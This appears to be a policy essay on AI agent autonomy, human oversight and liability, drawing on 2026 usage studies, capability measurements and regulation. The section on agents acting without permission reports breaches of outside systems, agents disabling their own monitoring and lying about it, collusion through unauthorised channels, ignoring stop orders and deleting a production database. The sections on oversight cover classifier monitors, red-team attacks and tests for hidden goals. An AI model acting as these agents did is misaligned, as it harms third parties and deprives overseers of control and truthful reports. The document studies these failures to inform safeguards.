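Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are a model's requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a program or send a message. These calls come from thousands of customers' own software, and Anthropic can't link them into whole jobs. The second set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where its researchers can follow each session from start to finish. The researchers define an agent as any system that can make tool calls, so the figures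 include some systems that are closer to Karnofsky's tool because a person approves every action.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Claude Code usually works alone only briefly. The median turn, from when it starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks the models could already do more alone than users let them. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people also went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

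Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times.

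Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening, and cites it as an argument against laws that would require approval of every action. That seems plausible, but people who come back 750 times may have trusted the agent more from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people left 91% of turns uninterrupted because the work was going well or because they weren't watching.

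A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the sampled tool calls. This is an upper bound because Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. So probably at least a quarter of the calls had nobody involved, although customers may have reviewed the work later without Anthropic seeing it. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

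Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that included an irreversible call could be higher, because one job can involve many calls. If an agent makes 500 calls during a job and one sends a disastrous email, only 0.2% of its calls were irreversible. Some of the riskier groups of calls involved moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory or retrieving patients' records, but Anthropic couldn't tell which calls had real effects and which were tests.

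### Who decides what to do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

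This is quite different from the tool Karnofsky had in mind, because a Claude Code user mostly chooses the goal and leaves the actions to the system. The user is still in charge of the project, but the system is an agent while it carries out each instruction.

The study leaves out sessions that run without a user taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. The share of decisions made by people across all use is therefore probably lower than these averages.

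Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has run in "auto mode" by default for subscribers to its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and interrupts only when one looks dangerous, for example because it would be irreversible. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may still allow some risky actions, and recommends using the mode in isolated environments. The February figures on approval predate this change, when users had to choose to stop being asked.

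Some of the heaviest use of agents is inside AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the staff. Staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

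In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures from OpenAI. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

### What the products allow

Company records show what some users choose, but a product's design limits the choice. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields of information about each, using public documents and developers' corrections, and did not test the products. They rated autonomy on the five-level scale of user roles, from operator to observer:

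| Type of product | Number of agents | Usual level | What happens while it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Many do one set of actions, then wait for the user |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Some give the user little chance to step in before they finish |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during set-up, 3 to 5 in use | An event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody present |

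A single product can cover most of the scale. ChatGPT's agent answers questions and acts on websites in the same window, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not realise which requests will have consequences. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

The AI Agent Index website identifies 13 of its 30 agents as having the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers may have tested the other nine without publishing the results, but a regulator relying on public documents would know very little about those agents. Almost all 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so evaluators could concentrate on a few models, but they would then miss any risks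 from the scaffolding and permissions that each developer adds.

The Index can't show how common agents are, because a system had to be highly agentic to be included. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure would include a company with one small trial, so it is weak evidence that agents had taken over much work.

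In Anthropic's usage data, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls in the February sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Long programming jobs involve many calls, so the sample probably overstates software's share of the jobs agents do. Even within Claude Code, writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October and April. The fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law.

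Anthropic also found that people in other occupations did nearly as well with Claude Code as programmers did. About 26% of their sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as a passed test, compared with 30% for people in software jobs. A lack of programming skill is therefore unlikely to keep agents confined to software. They may be held back for longer in fields where results are hard to check, since a lawyer can't test a contract by running it the way a programmer tests code.

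### How long a task agents can complete

METR, the organisation that assessed AI's contribution to Anthropic's research, measures what agents can do when nobody steps in. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing. The length is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to each agent's results, which has roughly this form:

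```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed half the time on a 40-hour task, 80% of the time on a ten-hour task, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. These figures are illustrative, since METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would need many more very short tasks to measure. But the 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to an owner deciding whether to leave an agent alone with customers' money.

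An average can also hide whether failures are predictable, as Narayanan complained about agent benchmarks. METR gives some evidence on this for GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates have risen quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

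METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had given only about a one-in-five chance that this length would pass 40 hours by the end of the year.

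The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human times for the new, longer tasks are also mostly estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

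AI systems do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

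*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with companies' records of tasks that their own staff assigned. At 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the horizons in practice at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of anybody's job.

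People who work with the models still benefit when the models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This counts in favour of tools, although the speed-up measures the newer model's contribution, not the person's.

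### Two ways of doing science

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Seen from the outside, the model was a tool, however long it worked on each problem. People chose the questions, and the model returned manuscripts for mathematicians to use or ignore.

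About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry that people couldn't check what a powerful tool told them. A mathematician can rely on a checked proof without following every step, as long as the formal statement matches the problem. People still have to check the other papers themselves. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

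In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody could have approved each step at that speed. If every agent ran throughout, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, which would take one full-time employee about ten years.

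It is less clear how much the agents did by themselves. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

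The mathematics supports Aguirre's claim that tools can deliver major scientific benefits, at least where a computer can check the answer. The enzyme search supports Gwern's view that agents have an advantage when there is far more to explore than people can supervise. But searching a database is a fairly limited action, and scientists could allow it without letting the agents run a laboratory. Neither project came close to replacing everything scientists do to develop a technology, which Karnofsky's first description of transformative AI would require.

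### What agents did without permission

Usage data can show what people allowed agents to do, but OpenAI has also published cases where its agents did more than they were allowed to. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports a total of 19 such cases as of 16 October, most of them from May or June.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

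In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI systems undergoing cybersecurity tests had evaded controls, worked together through unauthorised channels and compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Chesterman, 2026, *They can book trips and manage work projects*). OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model, and computing power for that class of model fell by 59% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the reduction, so the restrictions mostly moved work to other models.

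On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because one company chose what to publish and nobody outside it knows how many agent runs went well. Several of the cases also happened during testing or research, where agents may have more freedom than customers give them. But they do show that an agent can act outside its stated limits. They are milder than the loss of control that worries Bengio, since OpenAI could still shut its systems down, but the Medicare breach reached a government system whose owners had never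 agreed to take part.

### How much of the tool case is left

The tool case no longer describes what AI can do. Companies sell agents that can complete long software tasks alone, and some can run for an entire job with little chance for anyone to step in. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so people still matter even in the field where agents are strongest, but a system can be an agent long before it can replace a whole research team.

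The view that AI systems are tools describes what people allow them to do better than what they can do. In interactive use, people choose most of the goals, most turns are short, and users often correct the work. Anthropic calls the gap between what its models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". This gap is real for software tasks with clear results, but it is probably smaller than benchmarks imply, because users who restrict an agent that fails at messy work are responding to a limit on what it can do.

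Permissions can also change much faster than abilities. When auto mode became the default in August, many users no longer had to approve routine actions, even though they hadn't installed a new model or decided to trust the old one more. Someone who expects powerful AI to remain a tool because people are cautious today is therefore relying on settings that a company can change overnight. The public knows least about the most autonomous uses, such as jobs that run without a user and experiments inside AI companies, so the usage data probably makes current AI look more like a tool than it is.

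The first transformative system could still be a tool. The most promising route is through fields like mathematics, where people can ask a hard question and a computer can check the answer. In most other fields, somebody has to run experiments or deal with customers, and companies are already giving some of that work to agents. As AI improves, people will probably keep making the decisions in that work only if somebody requires it.

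## Human oversight: approval, monitoring and stopping

Laws often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person should do. Someone using a tool has to judge its answer before acting on it, while someone responsible for an agent has to decide what it may do, notice when it goes wrong and stop it, often while it acts faster than anyone can follow.

### Judging a tool's advice

Automation bias leads people to follow a system's bad advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission, and to miss problems the system didn't flag, an error of omission. But people also reject good advice. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the tool useless, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. The aim is calibrated trust,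 where people rely on a system only as much as its accuracy in that situation justifies.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% even among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the product and chose its errors, so these figures don't estimate error rates in real hospitals.

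AI advice that is usually right can help a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft assistant for analysts who sort suspicious emails. Analysts who used it improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% compared with a control group. Bono works for Microsoft, so an independent replication would be useful.

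Doctors in a 2024 trial seem to have made the opposite mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Doctors with the model either didn't ask it the right questions or didn't use much of its answers.

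People may also behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no signs in doctors' notes that they were adopting the chatbot's assessments. This is somewhat reassuring, though the doctors might not have read the assessments.

Most of these studies used questions with a right answer, but many important decisions don't have one. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advice programme for farms with Claude Code and recommend whether to expand or end it. At four points they had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The specialists didn't know this, and they chose the agent's side 86% of the time. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and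 only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent also argued for one of the two final recommendations, but this had a smaller effect that may have been due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the trial used fictional farms, the task took about an hour, and the researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started. People would probably argue more over their own projects. Still, Claude Code influenced these decisions by giving advice, which a tool can do just as well.

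A government that expects tools should therefore pay for better reviewing, and there is some evidence on what works. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem, but can otherwise make it worse. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Products should therefore make it as easy to reject an answer as to accept it.

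Reviewers also need to keep their skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight depends on, and that developers leave nearly all the checking to users. A hospital could have its radiologists read some scans without AI, which would take time but show whether they can still do so.

### Why approval of every step breaks down

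An agent that takes 1,000 actions in a run creates a different problem. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the person catches 80% of harmful actions, then:

```
review time          = 1,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours
harmful actions left = 1,000 × (1 / 1,000) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.2
```

The reviewer spends a full working day on each run, and on average one harmful action still gets through every five runs.

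Even an 80% catch rate is probably optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, 0.95 harmful actions would remain per run, which is hardly better than having no reviewer.

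Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review would have raised that to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands the check missed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's data is at stake. But Anthropic also found that its real users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe, but a person who approves nearly every request will find it hard to stay alert.

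Some harm also can't be seen in any single step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and later emails someone outside the company. Each action may be routine, but together they may leak secrets. A person who sees only the email can't tell, and the agent's whole history is too long to review. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

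### Limits, records and an off switch

Agents make other safeguards more valuable, especially those that don't need a person's constant attention. An agent without permission to send email can't send a bad one, even when its user is too tired to check. Written instructions are much less reliable. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

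SmarterArticles also describes what happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In her much larger real inbox, the instruction to wait apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting messages. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, so she had to run to the computer.

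Yue sent her order to stop to the same model that had lost her first instruction. A reliable off switch has to work outside the model, by ending the program or cancelling the passwords it uses. If the agent has started other agents or rented servers, the switch has to shut those down too. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records could leave them inconsistent, so engineers need to plan safe stopping points.

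Stopping an AI system late matters less if its actions can be reversed. An email service that keeps deleted messages for 30 days reduces Yue's problem to an inconvenience. Companies can make many other actions easier to reverse by keeping backups, delaying large payments or releasing new software to a few customers first. This doesn't work for leaked secrets, which nobody can take back.

Activity logs record what an agent did and in what order, so that people can investigate afterwards. They should be stored where the agent can't edit them, because OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's monitoring. An agent identifier connects each action to a particular agent and to the person or company responsible for it. A bank that receives 500 strange requests could then see whether they came from one agent or 500, and whom to call. Currently, even the model's developer often can't tell,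 as with the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a full record of an agent's work also reveals a lot about its user.

Real-time monitoring software checks each action in light of the agent's earlier ones and pauses the agent when the combination looks dangerous. It could catch the database leak that a human approver would miss. But the monitor can also be wrong, and people learn to ignore it if false alarms are frequent.

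These safeguards matter much less for tools, which have few permissions to limit and no ongoing activity to stop. Logs are the main exception, because they can show that an AI influenced a decision when the decision-maker doesn't mention it.

### Should the law require approval?

In February 2026, Anthropic advised governments against requiring people to approve every action, which it said "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." It thinks rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The experiment with paid testers, which it published six months later, supports its advice against requiring approval of every action.

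Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to agents. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. Its evidence comes mostly from programming, and it acknowledges that people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval in fields where the work is harder to check.

The case for requiring approval is much stronger for a few high-stakes actions, particularly where a mistake would mainly harm people outside the company. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people engage when the question seems worth their time. Anthropic designed Plan Mode around this, letting users edit and approve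 a whole plan before the agent starts.

The review time is also manageable. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's February sample, a run of 1,000 actions contains eight. A reviewer could check them in 40 minutes, at five minutes each. This assumes that software can identify those eight correctly and that any harmful action is among them.

An incident from July 2026 shows that human review is valuable but can be fragile. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, describes cybersecurity tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer caught the attempt.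 Neely concludes that people who approve actions need independent information, because an agent's own account may mislead them.

A good approval rule would name the actions it covers, such as payments above a set amount or the deletion of records that have no backup. It would require companies to show reviewers evidence that the agent didn't write, and to let reviewers refuse requests without penalty. It should also include tests of whether reviewers catch dangerous requests. Airports test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans, and companies could similarly plant requests that look dangerous but are harmless. A regulator could then ask for the share of planted requests that reviewers caught and the share of good requests they wrongly refused.

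Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to Anthropic's standard than to a rule that people approve every action. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. The article prescribes approval only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

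Because Article 14 ties oversight to autonomy, it can work for both tools and agents. Its weakness is that it requires awareness of automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still have it. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that British regulators also want human involvement in significant decisions to be more than rubber-stamping, but the regulators' paper isn't binding.

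Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists it among the high-risk duties that the Commission proposed to postpone. Those duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, and companies could use the time until then to measure how well their reviewers perform.

### Checks from outside the company

Outside testing is useful for both tools and agents, but the tests have to differ. For a tool, testers should measure whether people make better decisions with it, including when it is wrong. For an agent, they need to run long tasks with the permissions and scaffolding that customers will use.

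Auto mode is a good example of what outsiders add. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to be hard, so the figures don't predict how often the check fails in normal use. But Anthropic couldn't have shown this improvement convincingly with tests it wrote itself.

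Incident reporting lets other companies fix a fault before it harms their customers. Australia waited about three months to hear about the Medicare breach, which is a strong argument for a legal deadline. Incidents involving tools are harder to report, because when a doctor follows bad advice, the result looks like an ordinary medical error, and the trial with 50 analysts suggests that the doctor may not mention the AI. Investigators would need to ask routinely whether anyone had consulted an AI system, and keep a record of its answer.

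Evaluators inside AI companies can see unreleased systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee agents' actions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access much like its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

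This arrangement would be worth having even if the most powerful systems were tools, because a company could use an unreleased tool to gain an advantage without outsiders knowing. It is more urgent for agents that do AI research, since much of their work never reaches a customer. But it is voluntary, so a company could end it when the findings became embarrassing. A law could guarantee access and let a court or regulator settle disputes over redactions.

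### Tests for hidden goals

A hidden goal is one that a system pursues without its developers knowing. Researchers can look for such goals by examining a model's internals, or by giving it a chance to pursue one when nobody seems to be watching.

These tests matter more for agents, because an agent can pursue a hidden goal through thousands of actions that nobody reviews. It could also behave well until it has wider permissions. If a test fails to detect the hidden goal, the agent could do damage before anyone can object. An agent should have to pass such a test before it gets wide access.

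A tool with a hidden goal has to work through people's decisions, which doesn't always limit it much. The 50 analysts could have rejected the agent's arguments, and mostly didn't. The researchers had told the agent which side to take, so the trial isn't evidence that models have hidden goals, but it gives a rough idea of what a model with one could do. If 10,000 analysts who would otherwise split evenly all used the same model, and followed it as often as the participants did, about 3,600 would change sides. Unlike the analysts' individual biases, which would partly cancel out, the model's bias would push them all the same way.

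Testers can look for this with fairly little effort by asking a tool the same question in many forms, or by comparing its answers with those of models from other companies. A consistent lean might be only a habit from the training data, but users would want to know about it either way. Developers should also test the underlying model for hidden goals before releasing it as a tool, because somebody may soon turn it into an agent.

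### A verdict on each measure

Requiring human approval for every action comes closest to having opposite effects for tools and agents. It is mostly harmless with tools, since a person acts on the answer anyway. With agents, it can do harm if a company or a court treats thousands of careless approvals as proof of safety. Most of the other measures help in both cases, but by different amounts.

| Measure | With tools | With agents | Verdict |
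|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer training, and deciding before seeing the AI's answer | The main safeguard | Useful for the few decisions that reach a person | Robust, and worth most with tools |
| Approval of every action | Adds little | Slow, and people stop reading | Don't require it |
| Approval of named high-stakes actions | Adds little if people already decide carefully | Can prevent the worst mistakes | Require it, and test the reviewers |
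| Limited permissions and reversible actions | Little to limit | Work without constant attention | The first priority for agents |
| Logs and identifiers | Show when AI shaped a decision | Show what happened and who is responsible | Robust, with privacy limits |
| Real-time monitoring and shutdown | Mostly useful against misuse | Often the only way to act in time | Much more valuable with agents |
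| Outside testing | Should include the tool's users | Should include scaffolding and permissions | Robust |
| Incident reporting | Hard, because AI's role is easy to miss | Easier if there are good logs | Robust, with a legal deadline |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Reveal private use of powerful tools | Reveal what internal agents do | Robust if the law protects their access |
| Tests for hidden goals | Matter when many people rely on one model | Needed before granting wide access | Robust, but more urgent for agents |

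## Liability for harm

Reviewers and automated checks will miss some mistakes, and liability rules determine who pays for the resulting harm. These rules also give companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

Many lawyers and economists would put the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. A landlord who can fix a loose stair for $50 should pay for a fall, because otherwise every visitor would have to inspect the stairs. The position paper *AI Agents & Liability* asks who that person is when an agent does the harm, and what care they should have taken. With a tool, it is usually the person who acts on the advice, but with an agent it could be any of several companies, so a rule written for one case can make the wrong party pay in the other.

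### One mistaken payment

A building company owes a supplier $200,000. It receives a fraudulent email, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details, and the money goes to a criminal.

In the tool version, an AI system reads the email and drafts the payment, and an accountant approves it without phoning the supplier. The call would have taken five minutes, and accountants know that changed bank details are a warning sign. She and her employer could have prevented the loss most easily, so it makes sense for her employer to bear it. The tool's maker should share the loss if its product undermined her judgement, for instance by displaying "bank details verified" when it had not checked them.

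In the agent version, the software pays the invoice overnight and nobody reads the email until the supplier complains. Four parties could have stopped it, and each lacked something that another had:

| Party | What it could have done | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to distrust instructions that arrive by email | Knowledge that this customer pays invoices with it |
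| Product builder | Make the software hold any payment to a changed account | Knowledge of the customer's suppliers |
| Deployer (the building company) | Cap the payments the agent can make alone | Any way to inspect the model |
| User (the employee who set the task) | Ask to see unusual invoices first | Perhaps any idea that the agent could pay them |

The product builder probably had the cheapest fix, because one change to its software would protect every customer. But if the builder had included a hold and the model had bypassed it, the developer would be better able to prevent the next loss.

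Responsibility is just as hard to assign in real cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a Cursor coding agent, running on a Claude model, that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. The agent had hit a problem with a password, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it, all in about nine seconds. It broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the token allowed the deletion, the cloud platform never asked for confirmation, and the backups were stored close enough to the database to be deleted with it. Brinsa concludes that access usually determines how much damage is possible, which is a good reason for whoever grants the access to bear part of the liability.

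Agents also raise the question of whether their owners are bound by what they do. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *Agentic AI Part II* that the law is unsettled, but when a consumer's agent makes a purchase, the answer will probably depend on how much authority the consumer gave it, whether the set-up gave the seller reason to rely on that authority, and what confirmations the software required. The question rarely comes up with a tool, because a person makes the purchase.

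### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Most accident law uses negligence, under which people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, expressed reasonable care as a formula:

```
a precaution is due if   B < P × L
```

B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

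Suppose a firm uses agents to pay out money that it holds for other people. Each agent has a 3% chance per year of sending $200,000 to the wrong account, and delaying payments when account details have changed would reduce this to 1%. The delay lowers the chance of the loss by 2 percentage points, so P × L is $4,000. If the delay costs $2,000 a year per agent, a firm that leaves it out is negligent. If it costs $6,000, the firm can leave it out and owes nothing when money goes to the wrong account.

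Under strict liability the firm pays for harm whether or not it was careful. A sensible firm takes the same precautions under either rule, buying the $2,000 hold and refusing the $6,000 one. But the cheaper hold leaves a 1% risk, which is an expected loss of $2,000 per agent per year, and a careful firm doesn't pay for that loss under negligence. If each agent brings in $1,500 a year after the cost of the hold, the firm will then run as many as it can, even though each one costs other people more than it earns. Strict liability would make the firm pay the $2,000, so it would stop running the agents until they became safer or more valuable.

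Strict liability discourages a risky activity itself, while negligence mostly regulates how carefully people do it. The difference matters for agents because a firm can go from running ten agents to ten thousand in an afternoon, and nobody yet knows how to remove the risk that remains after taking care. It also matters when a developer releases a powerful tool to the public, because some danger may remain even after every reasonable precaution.

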